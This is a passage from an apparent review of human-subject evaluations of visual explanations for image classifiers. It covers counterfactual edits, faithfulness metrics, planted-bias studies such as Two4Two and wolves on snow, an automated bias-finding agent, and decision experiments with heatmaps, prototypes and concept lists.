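Another 50 people judged the DiffEx edits for eight or ten attributes of birds and of faces (the paper gives both numbers). They saw each picture before and after the edit, with the name of the intended attribute. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the edit showed the intended change and how well it avoided changing anything else (*disentanglement*).

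The edits scored 3.4 for birds and 3.7 for faces on making the intended change, and 3.2 for both on disentanglement, or leaving everything else unchanged. A score of 3.2 is barely above the middle of the scale, which suggests that people often saw something else change, though the ratings don't record what. It doesn't support Kazimi and colleagues' conclusion that their edits kept unrelated changes to a minimum.

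### How large an edit should be

Most methods search for the smallest edit that changes the label. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write this aim as

minimise d(x, x̃), subject to f(x̃) < 0 and x̃ ∈ M.

Here x is the original picture, x̃ is the edited one, and d is the distance between them. The classifier's score f is positive for the original label, so a negative score means the label has changed. M is the set of realistic pictures, used to exclude meaningless pixel noise.

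Bender and colleagues argue that the smallest edit that changes a classifier's output is often a poor explanation. If a face is on the border between "smiling" and "serious", a faint mixture of unrelated changes can switch the label. A viewer learns more from an edit that clearly changes the mouth and leaves the rest alone. Restricting the search to realistic pictures doesn't solve the problem, because the output can also change erratically between two realistic pictures that look almost the same.

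A hypothetical classifier of perceived age illustrates the trade-off. It computes 2.0 × grey hair + 0.1 × wrinkles − 1.0 and outputs "old" if the result is above zero, ignoring glasses. The table shows one photograph and three edits of it.

| Picture | Grey hair | Wrinkles | Glasses | Score | Label | What a viewer would probably report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.08 | Young | |
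| Small edit | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | +0.02 | Old | No change |
| Medium edit | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | +0.62 | Old | Greyer hair |
| Large edit | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1 | +0.96 | Old | Glasses |

The small edit changes the right attribute, but the change is below the just noticeable difference, so nobody can confirm it. The large edit is easy to see, but it also adds wrinkles and glasses. An editing network could easily add them if the older people in its training photographs tended to have all three attributes. Most viewers would mention the glasses, which had no effect on the classifier's output.

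Making each change separately would expose the mistake. The score stays at −0.08 with only the glasses added and rises to −0.04 with only the extra wrinkles. It rises to +0.92 with only the greyer hair, so the hair changed the label.

Editing attributes separately can also miss effects that may appear only in combination. Kazimi and colleagues report that changing lip colour or eye makeup alone barely affected an age classifier, while changing both shifted its output strongly towards "young". This could be a real interaction, but the 0-to-1 scale described earlier can produce the same pattern without one. Suppose each edit raises the internal score by 1.5, starting from −3. One edit raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.18, and both together raise it to 0.50. The joint increase in probability is more than three times the increase from one edit, although the effects on the internal score simply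 add up.

Real editing methods also change attributes correlated with the intended one. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows faces that an existing method, ACE, edited from "young" to "old". Some of the women acquired dark patches on the chin, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to the correlation between beards and age among the men in the data.

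Their own method tries to prevent such changes by minimising

L(F(x′), y′) + α · L_S(z, z′).

The first term is small when the edited image x′ gets the new label y′. The second penalises changes in features that correlate with the label but do not cause it, and α sets the strength of this penalty. As Qiao and colleagues raised α, fewer edits changed the label. They infer that many of the successful edits had relied on these correlated features.

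If so, the penalty can make an explanation less faithful. A classifier may use traces of a beard to judge age, and a method that never draws them would hide this. Qiao and colleagues accept that a classifier may rely on such features, but consider edits to them uninformative. Bender and colleagues disagree, and prefer an ugly picture that reveals what the classifier uses to a beautiful one that doesn't. They are right if the goal is to understand the classifier. The dark chin should stay in the explanation if adding it alone changes the output, and should be removed if it is only a by-product of the editing.

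### Measures for edited images

Researchers usually compare editing methods with automatic scores, which are much cheaper than asking people. The *flip rate* is the share of pictures whose label changes after the edit. A common measure of similarity to the original is LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look, with lower values for closer pictures. Qiao and colleagues also report the average number of attributes that an edit changed unintentionally. Their results for large face photographs include these:

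| Intended change | Method | Flip rate | Visual difference (LPIPS) | Unintended attribute changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | DiME | 90.0% | 0.169 | 2.52 |
| Smile | ACE | 77.5% | 0.035 | 2.76 |
| Smile | Qiao and colleagues | 97.9% | 0.033 | 2.42 |
| Age | DiME | 94.6% | 0.169 | 4.00 |
| Age | ACE | 63.5% | 0.045 | 5.73 |
| Age | Qiao and colleagues | 96.2% | 0.047 | 5.33 |

An edited image's similarity to the original is a poor guide to how many attributes changed. For age, ACE's images were much closer to the originals than DiME's but contained more unintended changes. Even the best result for age had four unintended changes per face, and a viewer might name any of them instead of the one that mattered.

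Bender and colleagues propose criteria that they adapted from a 1993 paper by Swartout and Moore on expert systems, an older kind of program that reasons from written rules:

- *Fidelity* is their term for faithfulness. One test is to train a second network to imitate the classifier and count how many successful edits also change the second network's label.
- *Understandability* means that a person can take the explanation in quickly. The measure is sparsity, 1 − avg|Δ| / max|Δ|, where Δ lists the changes in attribute values and the average leaves out the largest change. It equals 1 if only one attribute changed.
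- *Sufficiency* means that the explanation contains enough information to act on. The measure is diversity, 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂), for two edits of the same picture. It is 0 if both edits change the same attributes in the same proportions.

A method with a high flip rate can still do badly on the fidelity test. In one experiment, the classifier had to detect smiles in photographs where a copyright tag was correlated with smiling. DiME changed the classifier's label for 88.5 per cent of the pictures, but only 12.4 per cent of these edits also changed the imitation's label. Bender and colleagues' method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, had a flip rate of 94 per cent, and all of its successful edits also changed the imitation's label. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because the method uses another imitation of the classifier to guide its edits. An edit may also fail the test because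 the imitation is imperfect.

The measures give these results for the invented face. For the fidelity test, suppose the imitation's weight for grey hair is 1.9 instead of 2.0.

| Measure | Small edit | Medium edit | Large edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the label change? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total change in attribute values | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.90 |
| Unintended attribute changes | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sparsity | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
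| Does the imitation's label change? | No | Yes | Yes |

The medium edit is the only one a viewer could both see and name correctly, but the invisible edit scores just as well on sparsity and the number of unintended changes, and better on similarity. The imitation rejects the small edit, but only because it barely crosses the border between the labels. An edit could pass all of these tests and still be too subtle to see. Bender and colleagues did not ask people to judge their pictures, so their understandability scores are calculations that assume a viewer can see each change.

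Diversity has a different weakness. In the invented classifier, grey hair is the only attribute that can turn this face from "young" to "old", since even a value of 1 for wrinkles would not raise the score above zero. Two correct explanations would therefore both grey the hair and get a diversity of 0. The measure makes more sense when several different changes can each flip the label. For a classifier that recognises blond hair, Bender and colleagues' method found that the label could be changed to "not blond" either by darkening the hair or by making the face look more masculine, for example with a beard. A viewer who saw only the darker hair would name the change correctly but would not learn that a more masculine face can also change the label.

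### True and false counterfactuals

Adding a beard doesn't change a person's hair colour, so the classifier's new label for the bearded face is wrong. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, call such an edited image a *false counterfactual*. In their example, a classifier learned to recognise smiles from photographs in which a watermark was usually bolder on smiling faces. The classifier's label for a serious face changes to "smiling" both when an edit adds a smile, which is a *true counterfactual*, and when it makes the watermark bolder without changing the mouth, which is a false one.

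A person tells true counterfactuals from false ones by looking at the edited picture and deciding whether the face is now smiling. A second model that doesn't share the classifier's bias can make this judgment instead. The *feedback accuracy* is the share of all counterfactuals produced that are true. Delzer and Bender correct the classifier by adding the false ones to the training pictures with their right label, "not smiling".

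Here, "false" refers to the new label. The picture with the bolder watermark may still be a faithful explanation, because the classifier does respond to the watermark. A viewer who names the watermark has therefore succeeded at the naming task and also found a fault in the classifier.

A true counterfactual is evidence that the classifier responds to the mouth, but the classifier may also respond to the watermark. The judgement can also be impossible. Kazimi and colleagues note that their edited birds don't look like realistic species, so no birdwatcher could say which species they are.

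### From edited pictures to ordinary photographs

When a viewer correctly names a change that altered the label, we know that the change is visible and that something in the edit affected this classifier's output for this picture. This alone does not show that the named attribute has the same effect in unedited photographs.

The label may change because the classifier responds to traces of the editing rather than to the intended attribute. A network that draws glasses on a face may also blur the skin around them, and the blur could be what changes the label. A useful control would be to draw something irrelevant in the same place and see whether that also changes the label. StylEx adds another complication because it edits the generator's copy of a photograph. Training brings the classifier's outputs for the copy and the original closer together, but doesn't guarantee that they match.

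The attribute may also matter less in practice than the edits suggest. Kazimi and colleagues found that adding a collar made their pet classifier much more likely to output "dog", and they suspect that more of the dogs than the cats in its training pictures wore collars. Suppose the edit changes the label of 80 cats out of 100, but only one cat in 200 wears a collar in the photographs that people submit. Collars can then cause at most 0.5 per cent of cats to be labelled "dog". The edited pictures contain no information about how common collars are. To find out how much the collar matters, someone would have to photograph real cats with and without their collars and compare the labels.

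## Classifiers with a known bias: can people find it from the explanation?

Adding a collar to a photograph of a cat can show that the collar changed that photograph's label, but not how much the classifier relies on collars in general. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by building a classifier that depends on attributes they have chosen. They show people an explanation of the classifier and ask which attributes it uses, and can then check the replies against the chosen attributes.

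Using a classifier with a known bias tests whether an explanation is faithful, which a visual check alone cannot do. If a network recognises marsh finches by the reeds and an explanation cites the striped chest, a person who believes the explanation will misidentify the bias. But a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the explanation was unfaithful or the person misread a faithful one.

Putting a bias into the training pictures doesn't guarantee that the network will learn it, so researchers also have to measure how much the network relies on it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays in one age class, "pre-puberty". After training, they added the tag to X-rays that the network had placed in other classes, and measured how often the label changed to "pre-puberty".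 They called a network biased if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10 per cent for every signal they tried.

### Two animals made of blocks

Sixt and colleagues wanted biases that were hard to spot, in pictures nobody had seen before. Their image generator, Two4Two, draws two kinds of animal from eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is shifted inwards in a Peeky and outwards in a Stretchy. A number from 0 to 1 gives the position of these legs. Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies have values from 0.48, so an animal between 0.48 and 0.52 is equally likely to be either. This overlap makes other attributes useful to the network.

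The researchers linked two more attributes, colour and block shape, to the class. In the overlap, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helped distinguish them when the legs didn't. Further from the overlap, the colours gradually became evenly mixed. Most clear Peekies had cubic blocks and most clear Stretchies had round ones, but block shape was random in the overlap, so it added no information beyond the legs. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

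They then changed one attribute at a time and recorded how the trained network's score changed. R² is the share of the variation in these score changes that a linear relationship with the attribute accounts for.

| Attribute | Link with the class | Labels that flipped | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Defines it | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| Colour | Helps in unclear cases | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Block shape | Adds nothing to the legs | 3.9% | 0.31 |
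| Posture: bending | None | 3.6% | 0.00 |
| Posture: turning | None | 3.5% | 0.00 |
| Background | None | 2.6% | 0.01 |

Changing the block shape flipped the label barely more often than bending the animal to change its posture did. But shape tended to move the score in a consistent direction, while posture moved it either way at random, so the answer key counts shape as relevant and posture as irrelevant. That definition is reasonable, but a participant who noticed that posture sometimes affects the output would lose a mark for saying so.

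### Three ways to explain one network

In the main study, 240 people recruited online each saw one of three explanations of this network, which labelled 96.7 per cent of test pictures correctly. Every explanation used 50 images.

1. *Images sorted by prediction.* Five columns ran from "very certain for Peeky" through "unsure" to "very certain for Stretchy". This was the baseline, since it shows only pictures and outputs.
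2. *Counterfactual images.* Each row showed one animal edited to give five different scores.
3. *Concept-based explanations.* Each row showed images that shared an unnamed internal feature, with the matching regions highlighted.

The counterfactuals came from an *invertible network*, whose calculations can run backwards. It turns an image x into a list of features z = φ(x) and computes the score wᵀz + b, where w and b are fitted numbers. To change the score, the researchers added a multiple of w to the features and ran the network backwards:

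x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

This changes the score by α·wᵀw, so α sets the size of the change. The classifier itself produces the edits here, whereas StylEx and DiffEx need a separate network to draw them.

For the concept-based explanations, the researchers kept the five internal features that correlated most with the score, but these correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34.

Participants marked each of five attributes as "relevant" or "irrelevant" and wrote a short justification. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on average, and answering "relevant" every time would score 60. All participants had a degree, watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests, and they received a 40p bonus for each correct answer. An earlier study, in which 50 people saw only the sorted images, had confirmed that the task left room for improvement. Of the valid participants, 49 per cent recognised that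 colour was relevant, compared with 86 per cent for the legs.

### What people found and what they missed

| Attribute | Sorted images | Counterfactuals | Concept-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Average | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

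The small difference between the sorted images and the counterfactuals was not statistically significant. People did much worse with the concept-based explanations than with either of these, and worse than they would have by guessing. About four in five thought the background was relevant, and more than half thought the legs were not.

Sixt and colleagues left out of these averages 48 people whose written answers suggested that they had misunderstood the task or not tried. Nine were in the baseline condition, 18 in the counterfactual condition and 21 in the concept-based condition. If confusing explanations caused some of the confused answers, the exclusions made the counterfactual and concept-based methods look better than they were.

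Many participants expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted completely and every time. One reasoned that if the legs mattered, only the legs and the nearby spine would be marked, but the highlighting always covered at least the whole animal. Highlighting the whole animal couldn't distinguish between colour, shape and posture. The failure may also have come partly from the particular features, which correlated so weakly with the score that even a person who understood a feature perfectly would have learned little about the score.

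People who saw the sorted images often missed the colour bias because they were looking for a strict rule, and the bias was only a tendency. One participant rejected colour because there were blue animals of both kinds. A counterfactual makes the tendency easier to see, because the same animal changes colour as its score changes. The advantage of counterfactuals on colour was statistically significant, but the researchers had not planned the comparisons of single attributes in advance, so it needs confirmation.

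Nearly all of the errors about the background came from people who noticed a slight change in it and concluded that it was relevant. In the counterfactuals, the background changed by an average of only 0.045 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for colour and 0.66 for the legs. Of the 62 people in this condition, 29 wrote that they saw no change in the background, while 21 did see one. Twelve of those 21 concluded that the background was relevant, and only about 13 people in total got the question wrong. The other nine who noticed the change decided that it was too slight to matter.

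A faint change therefore caused errors because some people could see it. The change may not have been a flaw in the edits, since changing the background alone flipped 2.6 per cent of labels. The errors about posture need another explanation, because people did equally badly on posture with the sorted images, which contained no edits.

### Wolves on snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran an older and simpler test of this kind in *Why Should I Trust You?*, using a classifier biased by the background. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, selected so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

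Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing the same photographs with the regions that LIME marked as important. The number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

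The change is large, but no group looked at the photographs twice without the explanations. Twelve students had already worked out the bias from the photographs and labels, and others might have done so on a second look.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the test with 242 people and gave each person only one kind of explanation. Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new photographs without any explanation, and did this three times. The classifier was wrong about half of the photographs, so knowing wolves from huskies was no help. Six heatmap methods took part, and these three did significantly better than no explanation:

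| Explanation while studying | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |
| Occlusion | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% |

The unrelated heatmap marked regions that tend to attract people's attention, regardless of what the classifier used. It did not improve predictions, so the other heatmaps did not help merely by giving people something extra to look at. This is better evidence than the original experiment that heatmaps can expose a bias. But snow suits a heatmap unusually well because it occupies different pixels from the animal, so a highlighted patch of snow needs little interpretation, unlike a highlighted Peeky.

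### Heatmaps made from the right answer

A heatmap can fail because it marks the wrong regions, or because people can't use it even when it marks the right ones. To separate these causes, *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) included an ideal heatmap, drawn by simple rules to reveal the right answer.

In one task, people with some machine learning experience compared two networks for detecting buses and trains. The researchers had trained one on mislabelled pictures, with cars, vans and trucks in place of buses and trains. Participants studied 32 examples and then decided, for each of 12 new images, which network was more likely to be right. If a network reported a bus or train, its ideal heatmap highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular area if there was no vehicle. If it reported neither, the heatmap highlighted some other object.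 The difference between the two networks' heatmaps always indicated the better one.

The other task used only the properly trained network. Participants predicted whether its output would change when a blur covered a large part of the picture. Some saw heatmaps only with the examples, and others also saw them with the test questions.

| Heatmap | When people saw it | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
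|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | Examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad | Examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM | Examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Ideal | Examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Ideal | Examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the heatmaps made a significant difference to either task. This is weak evidence that they are useless, because the 42 valid participants were split across seven conditions, about six in each, and a ten-point improvement could easily have gone undetected. The errors made with the ideal heatmap are more informative. Participants who saw it chose the wrong network about a quarter of the time, although reading it correctly would have given them every answer.

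The ideal heatmap seems to have helped people describe the networks. Five of the 12 people who saw it mentioned that one network misclassified cars and other vehicles as buses or trains, compared with one of six without a heatmap and three of 24 with an ordinary one. In the blur task, though, descriptions were worse with a heatmap. Five of six people without one described the main pattern, that an output of "no bus or train" stayed the same after blurring, compared with four of 12 with the ideal heatmap and three of 24 with an ordinary one. One person who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps thought the network detected streaks of similar colour. Im and colleagues conclude that explanations help people describe models, but their counts support this for only one of the two tasks.

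### An agent that tests its own guesses

Someone who suspects a bias after studying a heatmap could test the suspicion by changing the picture, but participants in these studies couldn't. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, automate such tests. Their agent, SAIA, is a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that also accepts images. Given a classifier and an object such as a vase, it works as follows:

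1. It retrieves the real photographs that get the highest scores for "vase" and lists attributes that might explain the scores.
2. It generates new pictures or edits existing ones to vary these attributes, and records how the scores change.
3. It revises the list and repeats the experiments until it reaches a conclusion, for example that the classifier gives higher scores to vases with flowers.
4. A separate copy of the language model describes ten vases with flowers and ten without, and an image generator draws them. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, the agent returns to step 2 with the new evidence.

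The agent stops after at most ten rounds, and usually after two to four. Ten rounds cost about three dollars.

To test this, the researchers built 130 classifiers with 18 kinds of known dependence. Each classifier combines an object detector with a second network that detects an attribute. For instance, a bird detector returns its full score if the bird is on a beach and a reduced score otherwise. Some of the dependencies go against stereotypes, such as a tie detector that gives higher scores to images of women.

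The agent's conclusions improved over the rounds and predicted the classifiers' scores better than the conclusions of three methods that did not revise them in this way. The agent did less well on dependencies that ran against stereotype. GPT-4 also judged which method's description was closer to the truth. For strong dependencies, it preferred the agent's description in 59 to 62 per cent of comparisons, a modest advantage over the 50 per cent that would mean no preference.

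Combinations of attributes were harder for the agent to identify. It found both attributes in four of five cases when the classifier's bias required both at once, but in only one of five when either was enough. One classifier of the second kind scored benches higher if they were wooden or on a beach, and the agent concluded that it favored traditional park benches in natural settings. A similar agent without step 4 never found both attributes in either test.

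Li and colleagues also ran the agent on widely used networks. It reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, which they used as a detector for self-driving cars, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. They compared the networks' average scores for real photographs with and without each attribute. For pedestrians, the score was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without. For teachers, it was 0.25 with a classroom and 0.23 without, a gap of 0.02, compared with 0.05 for generated pictures (0.22 and 0.17).

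A person still has several things to check, starting with whether the agent's pictures show what it requested. The image generator nearly always drew a man when the agent requested "a person wearing a tie", so an experiment meant to test the effect of ties could easily test the effect of men instead. When the researchers made half of the requests produce unrelated pictures, the agent noticed the problem in 80 per cent of the affected trials. A person looking at the pictures could catch some of the rest.

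The person also has to consider whether the description names the right attribute. Photographs of pedestrians on crosswalks may differ from other street photographs in how large or how visible the people are, and the comparison of real photographs did not rule this out. Li and colleagues leave it to the people who use the classifier to decide whether the dependence is a fault.

*DEXTER* (2025) generates written reports about classifiers, and 100 online workers rated how well each report reflected the presence or absence of a gender bias. Such ratings measure whether a report conveys the bias clearly to someone who has been told what to look for, but not whether the report is true or whether that person would have found the bias on their own.

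### Biases that nobody planted

Planted biases are probably easier to find than many real ones. Sixt and colleagues gave participants a list of five attributes, so they did not have to think of colour themselves. The agent's benchmark contains only dependencies that a short phrase can describe. A real network may depend on something nobody has thought of or has a word for.

Adebayo and colleagues warned half of their 200 participants about possible planted signals, then asked all of them how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training pictures that had most influenced the output, TCAV scores, or, in a control condition, only predictions. TCAV measures how strongly the output depends on an attribute the user has specified. It was the only explanation that helped people detect the bias, and only when they had been warned and the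 signal was visible. Because someone has to specify the attribute first, TCAV can't reveal a bias that nobody suspects.

However, the ratings may understate what people noticed, because Sixt and colleagues found in pilot studies that people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It argues that some explanations may reveal unknown biases, and proposes a way to measure this across different types of explanation. But people who haven't been warned about a bias may not notice it, even if it is measurable in the explanations.

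To find a bias, people also have to see explanations for images that can reveal it. Suppose one X-ray in 200 has a hospital tag, and an engineer examines explanations for 50 X-rays chosen at random. The chance that none of them has the tag is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent. Explanations for untagged X-rays may look normal even if the network relies heavily on the tag. A study that plants the tag and includes tagged images avoids this problem.

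Colin and colleagues ran two further experiments without a planted bias. In one, heatmaps helped people predict how a network would sort leaves from two plant families, and three of the six methods were significantly better than no explanation. In the other, none of the methods helped with a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The researchers suggest that a heatmap shows which parts of an image matter but not what about them matters, so it helps little when the highlighted parts of the two classes look alike. Heatmaps were less useful the more similar those parts looked, which makes this explanation plausible, but three datasets are too few to establish it. The best method also changed with the task. Saliency was among the worst methods for the wolves and the best for the leaves, so how well a method reveals a planted bias is a poor guide to choosing one for another problem.

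Even when researchers know that a dataset is unbalanced, the network may not use the attribute they expect. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes an automatic search for the patterns a biased network depends on. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the patterns it found only partly matched the annotated gender attribute. Suppressing the top-ranked patterns raised the network's accuracy on the group it classified least accurately by up to 10.4 percentage points, so the network did depend on them. A study that accepted only "gender" as correct could therefore mark a participant wrong for giving a more accurate description of the network.

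Sixt and colleagues argue that a method which fails on their simple animals would probably also fail on photographs whose attributes overlap. That is more plausible than expecting every success to carry over, although photographs have the advantage that people already have words for the things in them. They also point out that people often find real biases without any explanation method. Twitter users, for example, looked at what the site's image-cropping program did to their pictures and discovered that it favoured white people over people of colour. Participants examined the sorted images in a similar way.

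## Decision experiments: do attributes help people accept right labels and reject wrong ones?

Decision experiments measure how often people are right to accept or reject a classifier's label for a single photograph, with and without an explanation. People who use a classifier usually face this decision, whereas people looking for a planted bias judge the classifier as a whole.

The share of right labels that people accept and the share of wrong labels that they reject are more informative together than an overall score. If an explanation merely makes people more willing to accept any label, they will do better on the right labels and worse on the wrong ones, so its effect on the overall score will depend on the proportion of labels that are right.

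### Heatmaps and nearest examples

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people recruited online whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. About half judged ImageNet photographs of many kinds of objects and animals, and the rest judged photographs of dog breeds. Everyone saw the label, the network's confidence score, a short definition of the class and three random pictures from it. Each task had five groups: one saw nothing else, three also saw a heatmap, and one also saw the three training pictures of the labelled class that most resembled the photograph.

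These are the results for ordinary photographs, half of which the network had mislabelled:

| Additional explanation | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
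| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Nearest examples | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On ImageNet, people who saw the nearest examples did slightly better on both right and wrong labels. In one case the network had labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the examples showed a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. With dogs, the examples raised accuracy on right labels by about four points and lowered it on wrong labels by about nine. People accepted 73 per cent of all dog labels when they saw examples and 67 per cent when they did not, so the examples mainly made them more likely to accept a label. In a further test with dog pictures altered to fool the network, Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the examples often showed a breed almost identical to the true one. A viewer who can't tell the two breeds apart will take such examples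 as confirmation that the label is right.

The dog results also show that the mix of right and wrong labels affects whether nearest examples appear to help. If half the labels were right, people would score 56 per cent overall with the examples and 58 per cent without them. If 80 per cent were right, the same behaviour would give 70 and 68 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that nearest examples would give the highest score on a realistic mix of dog photographs, at 82.9 per cent. The network alone scored 81.1 per cent, using a rule that accepts a label only if the confidence score is high enough.

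They also tested 11 machine-learning researchers on ImageNet. The six who saw nearest examples averaged 76.7 per cent and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.0 per cent, but the groups were too small to show which explanation is better for experts.

### Agreement and distinction

People may judge a label by what they already know about the object and ignore the explanation. To prevent this, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) hid the class names. Its 19 studies, with 50 participants each, used two tasks. In the *agreement* task, participants saw a photograph with the explanation for one prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the *distinction* task, they saw explanations for four classes and chose the correct one. Guessing would succeed half the time in the first task and a quarter of the time in the second.

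The table gives the results for birds. BagNet produces a heatmap by adding up evidence from small regions, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match regions of the photograph to stored patches from training pictures.

| Explanation | Agreement: right predictions accepted | Agreement: wrong predictions rejected | Distinction: network right | Distinction: network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 32.8% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
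| BagNet | 75.6% | 42.4% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 46.4% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 37.2% | 33.8% | – |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, a tendency to believe a prediction once an explanation accompanies it. Their design can't establish that, because no group judged predictions without an explanation. They reasoned that such a group would have had nothing relevant to go on, but it would have shown how often people answer "correct" by default. In Nguyen and colleagues' dog task, people accepted 58 per cent of the wrong labels even without an additional explanation.

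The distinction task gives clearer evidence. When the network was wrong, people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps picked the true class 26.4 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. When asked which class the network had predicted, they were right 53.6 per cent of the time. The heatmaps therefore gave them some information about the network's prediction but almost none about whether it was right.

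*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that, for methods that use stored patches, HIVE relies on fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, hides the similarity scores and splits the patches by class, which is not how many of these models reach a label. This is a fair reason to doubt the ProtoPNet and ProtoTree results, but it does not apply to the two heatmap methods. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because their pilot participants found the full versions overwhelming; the complete ProtoTree, for example, has 511 decision points.

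Participants liked having explanations even though they used them poorly. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk setting, or 10.9 points in a high-risk one.

### How many attributes a person can check

None of these displays named an attribute. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied explanations that name attributes in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, and asked how many attributes people can handle. One of their examples explains the label "bedroom" with a weighted sum of 37 attributes. In order of size, the weights go from +4.2 for a bed, through −1.5 for a coffee table, to −0.1 for a flower.

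The 125 participants saw photographs of scenes. Three groups received a list of 8, 16 or 32 attributes and ticked the ones they could see, as the encoder g does in a CBM. The page then used the ticks to compute a score for each of four classes. Participants also chose the class they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each class instead of attributes.

| | 8 attributes | 16 attributes | 32 attributes | Example pictures |
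|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the attributes in the picture that people ticked | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per picture | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Model's output identified | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

People missed more attributes as the list grew. They also spent less time on each one, about 2.2 seconds in the shortest list and 1.4 seconds in the longest. Length may not be the only cause, since a longer list can include attributes that are harder to spot.

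For the attribute groups, the last row shows how often the class that scored highest based on a participant's ticks matched the model's output. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only pictures for which the correct ticks lead to that output, so a participant who made no mistakes would have scored 100 per cent. Even with eight attributes, participants' mistakes in checking the pictures led to the wrong class about a third of the time.

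The proposed limit of 32 attributes comes mainly from a second part of the study. Participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 attributes matched the model's output, and chose the length they preferred. Eighty-two per cent chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6 per cent chose 64. The performance results don't particularly support a limit of 32, because recognition had already dropped at 16 and nobody had to check a list longer than 32. The limit is therefore better read as the most attributes people will tolerate than as the number they can check reliably.

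These participants predicted the model's output but did not decide whether it was right, which is the decision a classifier's user faces.

### Two sparrows and six attributes

Bogani and colleagues tested that decision with a CBM. They used only six attributes because of the findings on long lists. Three indicate Le Conte's sparrow (a warm-coloured eyebrow, a warm-coloured chest and plain sides), and three indicate the Savannah sparrow (a crested head, a white throat and a striped chest). The photographs showed every relevant body part.

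In the final sample, 342 people each classified ten photographs as one species or the other. The researchers assigned them to four conditions:

1. *No support.* Participants saw only the photograph.
2. *Label only.* They also saw the model's label.
3. *Attributes.* They saw the label and six boxes, coloured to show which attributes the model had detected.
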